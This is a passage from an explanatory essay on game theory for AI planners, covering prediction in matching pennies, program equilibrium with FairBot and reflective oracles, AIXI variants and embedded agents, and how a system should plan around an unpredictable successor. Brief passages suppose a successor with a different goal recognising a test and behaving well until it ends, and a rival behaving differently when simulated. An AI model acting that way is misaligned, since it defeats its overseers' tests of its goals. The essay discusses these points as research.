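1. Matching pennies has no fixed point without randomness, so if both players predict well, at least one of them has to randomise.
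2. A perfectly rational player randomises only when its options look exactly equal. The matcher's options look equal only if it gives heads a credence of 1/2.02, or about 0.495.
3. In any given round, only finitely many histories are possible, so the matcher's learning rule can produce only finitely many forecasts.
4. If the matcher's payoffs came at random from a continuous range, the chance that one of those forecasts makes its options exactly equal is zero.

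So in almost every round, at least one player assigns a sizeable probability to a move the other is certain not to make. James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for short-sighted players. Foster and Young extend it to players who look ahead and might therefore use long conditional plans, which requires a much harder proof.

They say a player has learned to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts falls to zero over time, which allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare. Their main theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. Small random amounts, drawn once before play begins, change each player's payoffs. If these amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

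The version of the research game in which B profits from copying A has this structure. The original version doesn't, because it has two stable arrangements in which neither side randomizes. But Foster and Young also prove that if the changes follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, any finite game has some chance of becoming one in which prediction fails.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses reflective oracles to get around both theorems, and Wyeth and colleagues correct and extend that solution. Their class fails an assumption of each theorem. It isn't neutral in Nachbar's sense, because some of its random strategies have no non-random counterpart, and it excludes payoffs drawn from a continuous range, which Foster and Young's argument requires.

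### Settling for almost the best

Step 2 of Foster and Young's argument requires perfect rationality: players must act on even the smallest difference in payoffs. Against a fair coin, the matcher in the example expects 0.51 from heads and 0.50 from tails, so it must always play heads. If it tosses a fair coin instead, it expects 0.505, only 0.005 less per round. Two players who ignore differences that small can both keep tossing coins and correctly predict each other's probabilities.

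*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* turns this idea into a learning rule. Each player holds a hypothesis about the rival's strategy, plays a nearly best response to that strategy, and regularly tests the hypothesis against the rival's recent moves. When a hypothesis fails, the player adopts a new one. With suitable tests, such players spend most of their time close to an equilibrium, even if they know nothing about each other's payoffs at the start. But they rely largely on trial and error to find hypotheses that fit each other, and this can take far too many rounds to help systems like A and B, which decide once a quarter.

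Other simple learning rules correctly estimate how often a rival plays each move without predicting individual moves. In *fictitious play*, each player uses the frequencies of the rival's past moves as the forecast for the next round and plays a best response to it. If the rival has played heads 60% of the time, the forecast is a 60% chance of heads. In matching pennies, both players' frequencies approach one half, and so do their forecasts.

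Neither player chooses at random, even though the totals look like equilibrium play. Their moves come in runs of heads and tails that gradually get longer, and anyone who noticed could win most rounds. The players don't notice because each assumes that the other plays heads with some fixed probability. Nachbar argues that some naivety of this kind is unavoidable for players who choose best responses. In some games, requiring that a player be able to learn to predict a rival who reasons just as it does leads to a contradiction.

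B's long-run frequencies may be enough for a planner like A to estimate how much data-processing equipment the industry will buy over five years. But to choose its own project for next quarter, A needs to know what B will do that quarter, and its forecast of that can be badly wrong even if it has the frequencies right.

### Reading the rival's program

Reading each other's code, instead of learning from past moves, wouldn't immediately let A and B predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why. Like Lewis and Richardson's predictor and subject, two programs that simulate each other can't both finish, and without a time limit neither ever halts. The paper quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who argued that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

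More computing power doesn't remove the problem. With a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, A could predict ordinary programs but still couldn't, in general, predict a rival that had the same device.

Players can stop the regress in games where both gain from cooperating. The simplest method, which Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, avoids simulation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can compare the rival's text with its own, cooperate if the two are identical, and otherwise defect. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to a different one, so mutual cooperation is stable. But the method is very brittle, because two programs that work the same way will defect against each other if one has an extra space in its code.

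In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that responds to the rival's behavior rather than its code. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the rival playing against this same program and copies the rival's move. When the program plays against a copy of itself, each simulation has a probability *e* of being the last, so the chain averages 1/*e* calls, or 20 when *e* is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that called it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so two such programs always cooperate.

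The program is also hard to exploit. Suppose A uses it in the results-sharing game, and B shares with probability *p*. A then shares with probability 0.05 + 0.95*p*, so B expects

3(0.05 + 0.95*p*) − *p* = 0.15 + 1.85*p*.

B does best by always sharing, which gives it 2. If it never shares, it gets only 0.15. This assumes that B behaves the same way in A's simulation as in the real game. If B could tell the two apart, it could share only in the simulation.

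The method doesn't work in every game where players would gain from coordinating. Suppose A and B both use a program that chooses data with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates the rival and chooses the opposite. Each system avoids the choice that its simulated rival made, but the real rival makes its own random draws and may choose differently. Each chooses data about 51% of the time, independently of the other, so they collide almost exactly as often as if they had tossed coins. In 2025 Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised Oesterheld's program to more players and more outcomes. They also proved that, without a shared source of randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

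### Cooperating by proof

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and his co-authors replaced simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its rival will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, the same result that stopped A from approving its successor. Let φ be the statement "both programs cooperate". If there is a proof of φ, both programs will find it and cooperate, so φ is true. The programs' logic can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ. The programs can have different code, as long as their logic is strong enough to show that each will act on such a proof.

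FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it would get more by defecting. Bárász and his colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the rival would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. The search for this additional proof has to use a slightly stronger logic. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that the program will cooperate, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that FairBot's logic is consistent.

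Later work showed how sensitive these results are to details of the design. In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a program that looks more trusting than FairBot. It cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the rival will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other. If there is a proof that both defect, both will find it and defect. By the same use of Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists. A designer who relied on intuition would wrongly expect these two programs to cooperate and two FairBots to defect.

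Real programs also have to stop searching at some point, and two FairBots will defect if the proof they need is too long for either to find before it stops. They still cooperate if both limits are generous, but A would need to know that B's limit is generous too. The method also needs programs simple enough to prove things about, whereas A and B are large trained networks. And a company that wanted the benefits of looking cooperative could show its rival one program and run another.

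None of these designs helps in a pure contest, because the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. If B profits from matching A's choice and can read A's code, A's best defence is to choose by a genuinely random coin toss made outside the code, so that B can't learn the choice by reading the program.

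## Which formal models let an agent reason about itself and its rivals together?

Programs such as FairBot help only in games where both sides gain from cooperating. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed a much more general agent, AIXI, which is meant to do well in any environment that a program could generate. AIXI considers every such program, updates its credences on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. Its prior favours simple environments, giving a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup> to an environment whose shortest description takes *K* bits.

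AIXI cannot appear among its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that an ordinary computer could run, but no such program can do what AIXI does, because AIXI has to weigh infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will never finish. If systems A and B were both AIXI agents, each would have to model the other as an ordinary program, and no such model would be exactly right. Neither would have the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires, so the theorem would not guarantee that either learns to predict the other.

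### Adding the agent's own actions

AIXI also treats its choices as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating the player. The obvious repair, which they call *joint AIXI*, is to let the agent predict its own actions with the same mixture of programs it uses for its observations. Researchers had usually assumed this agent would fail, but apparently nobody had analyzed it in detail.

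Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in a very simple environment. On each turn the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. AIXI's predictor learns this pattern whatever the agent does. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns to predict reliably that the next reward will match the action. The total probability it gives to the rewards that occur falls towards zero, while AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

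The missing probability goes to programs that get stuck and never output another digit. Joint AIXI treats each action as evidence about which program is running, so a perverse series of actions can prevent it from ruling out the stuck programs. Rescaling the probabilities at each step to add up to 1 solves this problem and lets the predictor learn any environment without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this fix also works in random environments.

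These are worst-case results. The sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose one, so it could still behave well in reasonable environments. But nobody has proved that it does, and the usual proof method doesn't apply because joint AIXI's actual behavior is still not among the hypotheses it considers.

### An oracle that answers questions about its users

Reflective oracles put the agent and its hypotheses on the same level. Fallenstein and colleagues consider programs that can toss coins and can also consult an imaginary device, the oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a program and a number *p*, and asks whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than *p*. The program may itself consult the same oracle. For programs that are sure to finish, the rules are:

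- If the probability is above *p*, the oracle must answer yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, the oracle must answer no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Each answer to a tied question is a new random draw, so a program that asks twice may get different answers.

A program can be written to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, as program C did with its predictor. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If 1 − *x* is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes, which makes *x* equal to 1 and 1 − *x* equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − *x* is below one half, the oracle must always answer no, which makes 1 − *x* equal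 to 1, again a contradiction. So 1 − *x* must be exactly one half, which means the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

The rival that entered a market only when the published forecast was below one half followed nearly the same rule, and no published number was a correct forecast of its choice. The oracle gives such a rival a random yes or no instead of a number, which makes the rival's choice random too, so one half becomes the correct probability that it enters.

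### Matching pennies with an oracle

An agent with two options can use the oracle to find the better one with a single question. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the agent can describe a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (1 + utility of the first option − utility of the second).

This is above one half exactly when the first option has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half and takes the first option if the answer is yes, or the second if it is no.

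In matching pennies, let *m* be the probability that the matcher plays heads and *q* the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher expects a payoff of *q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability ½ × (1 + *q* − (1 − *q*)), which equals *q*. The mismatcher expects 1 − *m* from heads and *m* from tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *m*. The matcher's query is therefore whether *q* is above one half, and the mismatcher's is whether 1 − *m* is.

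1. Suppose *q* is above one half. The oracle must answer yes to the matcher, so the matcher always plays heads and *m* is 1.
2. Then 1 − *m* is 0, so the oracle must answer no to the mismatcher. The mismatcher always plays tails and *q* is 0, which contradicts step 1.
3. Suppose instead that *q* is below one half. The matcher always plays tails, so *m* is 0, the mismatcher always plays heads, and *q* is 1. This is a contradiction too.
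4. So *q* is one half. The same reasoning starting from *m* shows that *m* is also one half.

Both questions are ties, and the oracle has to answer each with a fair coin flip. Its answers supply the randomness, so the players need none of their own to choose a side. Each player asks one question and stops, which avoids the endless regress of two programs simulating each other.

Fallenstein and colleagues supply the agent with a description of what would follow from each option. This sidesteps the five-and-ten problem without solving it.

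### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle's answers depend on what programs do, and what programs do depends on the oracle's answers. To show that some set of answers is consistent, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a table of guesses. It contains a probability of "yes" for every question and a probability of outputting 1 for every program. Two rules revise the table:

1. For each question, compare the program's guessed probability with *p*. Set the probability of "yes" to 1 if the guess is higher and 0 if it is lower. If they are equal, any value is allowed.
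2. For each program, look one step ahead. If the program is about to toss a coin or consult the oracle, average the guesses for the situations that could follow. If it has finished, use its output.

A table that can stay the same under these rules describes a working oracle, so the proof must show that such a fixed point exists. Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous rule, but the first rule jumps from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues instead use an extension of a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which permits a jump if the rule allows every value in between at that point. For the rival that enters below one half, this fills the gap in its reaction curve with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at one half.

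They also prove that the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to the players' questions follow its rules. Every equilibrium of a game therefore corresponds to some reflective oracle. In A and B's original research game, one oracle assigns A to architecture and B to data, another reverses the assignment, and a third has each system toss a fair coin. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour any of the three. With either of the first two, A and B choose different areas only because they consult the same oracle, whose answers already determine who does what.

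Conversely, if a finite list of questions refer only to one another, and each program can consult the oracle only a limited number of times, one can build an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give valid answers. With 10 questions and at most three consultations per program, the game has 70 players.

### AIXI with an oracle

In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to address the grain of truth problem. They let AIXI's hypotheses be all programs that may consult such an oracle. These programs can carry out AIXI's own reasoning, so the resulting agent, *reflective AIXI*, considers environments that contain other agents like itself. If A and B were both reflective AIXI agents with the same oracle, each would assign the other's real strategy a positive probability from the start.

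Leike and his co-authors also showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*. This means an ordinary program can make a series of guesses at the oracle's behavior that get arbitrarily close to the right values, although nobody can generally tell how close a given guess is. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI without approximation. In this sense, an agent that can reason about its equals is easier to approximate than one that can't.

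The 2025 extension by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor uses a class that includes all computable strategies and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. In repeated games with known rules, the players learn to predict each other, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If the rules are unknown, the players also have to explore. One method is *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its credences, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

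### Improving one step at a time

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, forecasts its own choices, while Reflective AIXI plans its whole future and doesn't need to forecast them. Self-AIXI has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and a separate mixture of policies that it might be following. At each step, it picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as the policy mixture predicts.

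Suppose A is choosing between the architecture line, worth 5, and the data line, worth 10 if A stays with it and 2 if A gives up. If A is AIXI, it plans to start the data line and stay with it. If A is Self-AIXI, it first predicts whether it will stay. If its record suggests a 30% chance of staying, the data line is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so it chooses the architecture line.

Self-AIXI would stay if it reached mid-December on the data line, because staying is worth more at that point. It may learn from its other decisions that it usually takes the better option when the time comes. Once its forecast of staying rises above 37.5%, it will start the data line. Its forecasts then come to include each improvement in its behavior, and the next improvement builds on those forecasts. Looking one step ahead with forecasts that already assume one step of planning works like looking two steps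 ahead, and so on.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under certain conditions. One is that the agent's real policy is among those it considers. They assumed this, and later work with reflective oracles showed how to achieve it. Another condition concerns the gap between how well the agent expects to do and the best it could do. This gap must not be much larger after an arbitrary action than after the actions the agent usually takes. A would violate this condition if it planned well for projects it often starts but badly underrated itself on slow projects it never starts.

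Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, report that mixtures with AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses don't satisfy this second condition. They show that an agent doesn't need the condition if it plans further ahead as time passes, but it then loses much of the reduction in computation that made one-step planning attractive.

### Beliefs about whole universes

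Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about everything else, so its own choices tell it nothing about B, even if B is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, remove this separation. Each of their hypotheses is a *universe*, which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. If *h* is the history so far, *a* the agent's next action and *e* its next observation, the agent's overall forecast ρ has two parts:

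- ρ(*a* | *h*), the self-model, gives the probability of each action.
- ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), the environment model, gives the probability of each observation after a particular action.

The agent updates its credences in the universes after each of its own actions and after each observation. Suppose A thinks its training has given it a fixed preference for either data or architecture, with equal probability, and that B's training was the same. A then considers two universes, one in which both systems choose data and one in which both choose architecture. Before acting, A's credence that B will choose data is one half. If A chooses data, it rules out the second universe and becomes certain that B chooses data too.

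An agent with separate beliefs would consider all four combinations equally likely and learn nothing about B from its own choice. It would expect 7 from either line of work, the average of 10 and 4. The embedded agent expects 4, which is correct if the two systems share a fixed preference. Recognising the similarity makes A's forecast more accurate here, but it doesn't help A avoid B.

Meulemans and colleagues measure this kind of link by dividing the probability that a policy and an environment occur together by the product of their separate probabilities, then taking the logarithm. They call the result the *degree of functional similarity*. In the example, it is log<sub>2</sub>(0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)), or 1 bit. If it is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an agent with separate beliefs.

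The link can speed up learning. An agent's total expected prediction error over all time is at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*) bits, where *w* is its prior probability for the true universe. This limit is 1 bit for the embedded agent in the example and 2 bits for the agent with separate beliefs. These are upper limits, and in some cases both kinds of prior give identical predictions. Averaged over the universes the agent considers, weighted by its own prior, linked beliefs never give worse predictions than separate ones, but they can in a particular universe, such as one where B is less like A than the prior suggests.

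The agent chooses an action by using the environment model to compare what it expects after each one. This follows *evidential decision theory*, under which an agent takes the action that would be the best news to receive. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent would ignore what the action reveals about B and count only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential theory partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also think it fits current AI models better, since these models learn to predict what follows a given text or action and don't easily represent the effects of an outside intervention.

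The comparison is defined only if the agent gives every action some positive probability, which Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*. Otherwise the agent would have to divide zero by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can ensure this condition holds by including a hypothesis under which everything happens at random.

### Playing against a copy

Meulemans and colleagues apply the theory to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so if they cooperate, fear of retaliation can't be the reason.

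Suppose an agent has credence *c* that its opponent is an exact copy. If the opponent isn't a copy, the agent expects it to cooperate with probability *x*, whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2*c* + 2(1 − *c*)*x*

defect: 1 + 2(1 − *c*)*x*.

Cooperating is better by 2*c* − 1, so the agent cooperates when *c* is above one half. The value of *x* makes no difference.

The agents can reach this level even if they start well below it. Copies always make the same move, while independent agents match only some of the time, so each matching move is evidence that the opponent is a copy. Suppose *c* starts at 10%, so both agents defect in the first round. Let *m* be the share of possible strategies, weighted by the prior, that would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that did the same. After a run of joint defections,

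*c* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*m*).

If 5% of the strategies never stop defecting and half of the others drop out each round, *m* falls to about 0.11 after four rounds, and *c* rises to just over one half. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But if 20% of the strategies never stop defecting, *c* can't rise above 0.36, and two identical agents defect forever. For the agents to start cooperating, their starting credence must exceed *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the share of strategies that never stop defecting. This threshold is about 4.8% in the first case and 16.7% in the second.

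The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a high starting credence, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is good for copies of one model but weaker for A and B, which come from different companies and may resemble each other only in some respects. The example allows only for exact copies and unrelated agents, and a single round in which the moves differ would rule out a copy.

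Philosophers also disagree about whether cooperating with a copy is rational. Causal decision theorists say that an agent should defect, because its choice has no effect on its copy's choice and defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theorists reply that copies get 1 each if they follow this advice and 2 each if they cooperate.

### Equilibria between similar agents

If an embedded agent gives the true universe some positive probability, its forecasts of its own actions and of everyone else's become accurate over time. Meulemans and colleagues use this to show that, in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, such agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices, and nothing that happens contradicts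 those beliefs.

The beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. An *embedded equilibrium* is stricter because all the agents must agree on how the others would behave if one of them acted differently. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium in which the agents assume that the others would carry on as before. Cooperation between copies in a single prisoner's dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium but never a Nash equilibrium, because if one copy acted differently, the other would too. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents come close to playing an embedded equilibrium if they all start with the same beliefs about the game.

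The guarantees are much weaker when agents can't see everything and must also learn what their actions are worth. In that setting, any set of non-random policies, however foolish, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. If each agent believes that any other action would be disastrous, it never tries one and, like the agent that takes the $5, never finds out that it was wrong. The same is true of agents with separate beliefs, so modelling oneself as part of the world neither causes nor solves the problem. An agent that values information will explore somewhat, but a strong enough fear of disaster can outweigh that value, which is one reason for using Thompson sampling. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting it to embedded agents for future work.

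In this richer setting, an agent with separate beliefs can also learn to cooperate with its copy by coming to believe that its environment copies whatever it does. Its predictions on the path of play are as good as the embedded agent's, but it is mistaken about the cause. Someone who saw only the two agents' moves couldn't tell which kind of reasoning produced them.

### A predictor that consults itself

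The convergence results assume that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, which is hard to arrange when that universe contains the agent. Reflective oracles are one way to do this, and Meulemans and colleagues construct another, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions only about the predictor's own forecasts, such as whether the predictor gives more than a 70% chance that the next digit will be 1. The predictor is a mixture over programs that may consult this oracle, so it can make predictions about agents that use the predictor to make their own. As with reflective oracles, the probability determines the answer unless it exactly equals the threshold. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists for every suitable prior, but don't know whether it is unique.

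If a program has a 40% chance of outputting 1, a 40% chance of outputting 0 and a 20% chance of running forever, a reflective oracle may act as if the probability of a 1 were anything from 40% to 60%. The reflective universal inductor instead leaves the 20% chance of running forever out of its forecast. But all agents that use it must share one prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action. They can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can plan without limit and may have different priors.

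### What the models have in common

| Model | Does it model itself? | Can it model rivals that model it? | Is it computable? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Not rivals of its own kind | No | An ordinary program generates the environment |
| Joint AIXI | It predicts its actions, but its real policy is outside its hypotheses | Not rivals of its own kind | No | An ordinary program generates the actions and observations, which is false of joint AIXI's own actions |
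| Reflective AIXI | It has no separate self-model, but considers worlds containing agents like itself | Yes | No, but a program can approach it in the limit | All agents use the same reflective oracle |
| Self-AIXI | Yes, separately from its environment | Yes, if it uses a reflective oracle | No | Its real policy is among those it considers, and its self-forecasts hold up after unusual actions |
| Embedded universal agent | Yes, together with its environment | Yes | No | All agents use the same oracle and, with the reflective universal inductor, the same prior |

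The last three models show that agents can predict one another without contradiction, but they assume much of the coordination that A and B would need. A reflective oracle already includes a choice of equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the starting credence determines whether they cooperate or defect permanently. Two real companies have no common oracle, and their systems may start from different priors.

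Convergence could also take too long to be useful to A. The limit on total prediction error is small if the true universe is simple, but if that universe's prior probability is 2<sup>−100</sup>, the limit is 100 bits. A forecast of 50% for an event that was bound to happen uses up one bit, so A could do no better than a coin toss about B for 100 quarters, or 25 years, without exceeding the limit.

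None of the models treats computation as a limited resource. Agents get answers from the oracle immediately, and limit-computability sets no deadline for a good approximation. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation of reflective AIXI and add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. If A and the January version had the same oracle, the January version could outdo A by having seen more, but not by reasoning faster. These models therefore leave out most of what makes a more capable successor hard to predict. Logical induction does represent an agent that is still working things out, but its guarantees also concern only the long run.

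## Does this unpredictability undermine strategic planning?

The models in which agents can reason about one another still don't give A a usable forecast of the January version's experiments or of B's next move. This undermines A's plan only to the extent that the plan relies on such forecasts.

### The argument from future knowledge

The best-known argument that it matters a great deal comes from Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Historicism, as Popper used the word, is the view that history follows laws from which one can foretell its course. He had worked out most of the book by 1935, but thought it showed only that historicism is a poor method. In the preface of 1957 he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The outline in *Can we predict the future course of history?* has three steps:

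1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this step by pointing out that someone in the Stone Age who predicted the invention of the wheel would have to explain what a wheel is, and would then have invented it already. Popper himself supported step 2 with his earlier argument about machines that make predictions.

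This argument applies to A more than to most planners, because A's plan is mainly meant to produce new knowledge. Vinge's claim strengthens the argument. After giving up on his story about an amplified human, he wrote, in a passage Arbital quotes, that the creation of greater intelligences would be "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Suppose A tries to plan two years of research. The best experiment in each quarter depends on the results of earlier ones, and after January a more capable system will interpret those results. B will also react to whatever it learns about A. On this view, everything in the plan after the first few steps is guesswork.

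Popper himself did not go that far. The same preface allows predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. Popper had counted Marx among the historicists. A critic in Mises Wire mentions a related defence of Marx, that he pointed to tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. Whether or not that defence is right, plans can be conditional. A can decide now what it will do if the trial fails without predicting that it will fail.

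Step 2 is also weaker than it looks. We can often predict that a particular question will be answered by next year, even though nobody can state the answer before it is discovered. For example, a patient who has a blood test on Monday may know that the doctor will have the result on Friday, and can book an appointment for that day.

### What it is worth to leave a choice open

Suppose one of two research lines is worth 10 and the other 0, and A assigns each an equal chance of being the good one. If A picks a line now, the expected value is 5. If it leaves the choice to the January version, which will be able to identify the good line by then, the expected value is 10. A's forecast of which line the January version will choose is still 50:50, the most uncertain a forecast of two options can be, but this uncertainty doesn't reduce the plan's value.

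A has better reasons for doubt, since the January version may pick wrongly or have a different goal. Let *a* be the probability that it picks correctly if it is trying to, and *q* the probability that it shares A's goal. Suppose A gets nothing if the goal is different. Leaving the choice open is then worth 10*aq*, so A should wait only if *aq* is above 0.5. If both probabilities are 0.9, waiting is worth 8.1. If both are 0.7, it is worth 4.9, and A should pick for itself.

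Low values of *q* are more dangerous than low values of *a*, although the formula treats the two alike. A successor that shares A's goal but has learned nothing can still toss a coin, so *a* need never be below one half, and A does no worse by waiting. *q* has no such lower limit, and a capable system with a different goal may cause A a loss instead of just bringing it nothing. If A would lose 10, it needs *q* to be above 0.75 before it hands over the choice, even when *a* equals 1. If A would lose 90, it needs *q* to be above 0.95.

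Doubt about goals also builds up over generations. Suppose each new version keeps its predecessor's goal with probability 0.9, and a lost goal never returns. The original goal survives six handovers with probability 0.53 and seven with probability 0.48. Even if the seventh successor is certain to know which line is best, A can't sensibly leave the choice to it. If each version keeps the goal with probability 0.99, A can leave the choice to the 68th successor. How far ahead A can plan in this way depends on how reliably its successors keep the goal, and making them cleverer doesn't help.

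A can often improve on *q* by testing the January version. Suppose *q* is only 0.4, so that waiting is worth 4 and A would choose now, and that the test detects 80% of versions with a different goal and never rejects one that shares A's. The January version passes with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.52, and a version that passes shares A's goal with probability 0.4/0.52, or about 0.77. If A leaves the choice open after a pass and picks a line itself after a failure, its expected value is 0.52 × 7.7 + 0.48 × 5, or about 6.4. The test therefore raises A's expected value from 5 to 6.4, even though it doesn't help A predict what the January version will do. The 80% detection rate is the least certain assumption, because a version with a different goal may recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

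A workable plan for A would therefore fix the aim, the limits and the resources, and leave the experiments open. A might buy machines that both lines need, hold back part of the budget, and set a date by which the January version has to choose between the lines. This flexibility usually costs something. If continuing both lines until January costs 2, A needs *aq* to be above 0.7 for the flexibility to be worthwhile.

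Popper's argument does affect how A should write the limits. A list of forbidden methods can include only methods A can describe, and the January version may find others. Limits on money, computing power or access to outside systems apply whatever method the successor uses, as long as it can't get round them.

### When the planner's own preferences change

An agent's goals can also shift without retraining. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that anyone who doesn't discount the future at a constant rate can make a plan today and foresee wanting to abandon it tomorrow. An example is a person who cares much more about today than tomorrow but hardly distinguishes between day 100 and day 101.

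Suppose A gives half weight to everything that isn't immediate. Starting the data line on 1 December has a value of −1, continuing it in mid-December has a value of −6, and the results in March have a value of 10. On 1 December, the project looks worth −1 + ½(10 − 6) = 1, so A wants to start and finish it. In mid-December, the −6 is immediate and counts in full, so continuing looks worth −6 + ½ × 10 = −1 and A quits.

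If A doesn't foresee this, it pays 1 and gets nothing. If it does, it has the two remedies Strotz described. It can take its later choice as given and pick the best plan it will actually carry out, which here means not starting. Later writers call this *sophisticated choice*. Or it can bind itself in advance, for example by signing a contract that makes quitting expensive. On 1 December it should be willing to pay up to 1 for such a commitment.

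Sophisticated choice also works for a successor with different goals. If A expects the January version to drop any project that takes longer than a month, A can plan a series of one-month projects. Binding the successor is harder to justify, because it also stops the successor from using what it has learned. In the example with two lines, binding the January version to a line that A picks today reduces the value of the plan from 10 to 5.

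Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), studied how people can influence others by limiting their own options. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire may decide not to attack. The move works only if the other side can see it and believes it is hard to undo.

Public commitment solves most of the problem in the original research game, where A and B both do best by choosing different lines of research. If A publicly signs a long contract for machines that are useful only for architecture research, B's best response is to work on data, and each gets 10. If they had each chosen by coin toss, they would have averaged 7. A no longer has to predict which of two stable arrangements B expects, because the contract makes one of them obvious. But if B profits from copying A, the same contract hurts A by showing B what to copy.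 Public commitment helps A when B's best response to it is also good for A.

Binding oneself is drastic, and most plans don't require it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people with limited time to think rely on partial plans, which settle some questions and leave the details for later. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Tuesday can book a hotel and turn down a lunch in London without reconsidering the decision. They can still change the plan, but by default they keep it.

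A could adopt a plan of this kind by resolving to reopen the choice of line only if the trial error exceeds a stated figure. In mid-December it would check the error and, if it was within the limit, go on without asking whether continuing still looked worthwhile. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to keep to a plan one would reject on a fresh look. A more practical difficulty arises in January, because the new version didn't make the resolution and will treat the question as settled only if its training or instructions lead it to.

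### Doing without a forecast

Sometimes A can ignore what B will do. In matching pennies with the usual textbook payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose the matcher plays heads with probability *x* and the mismatcher with probability *y*. The matcher's average payoff is

(2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1).

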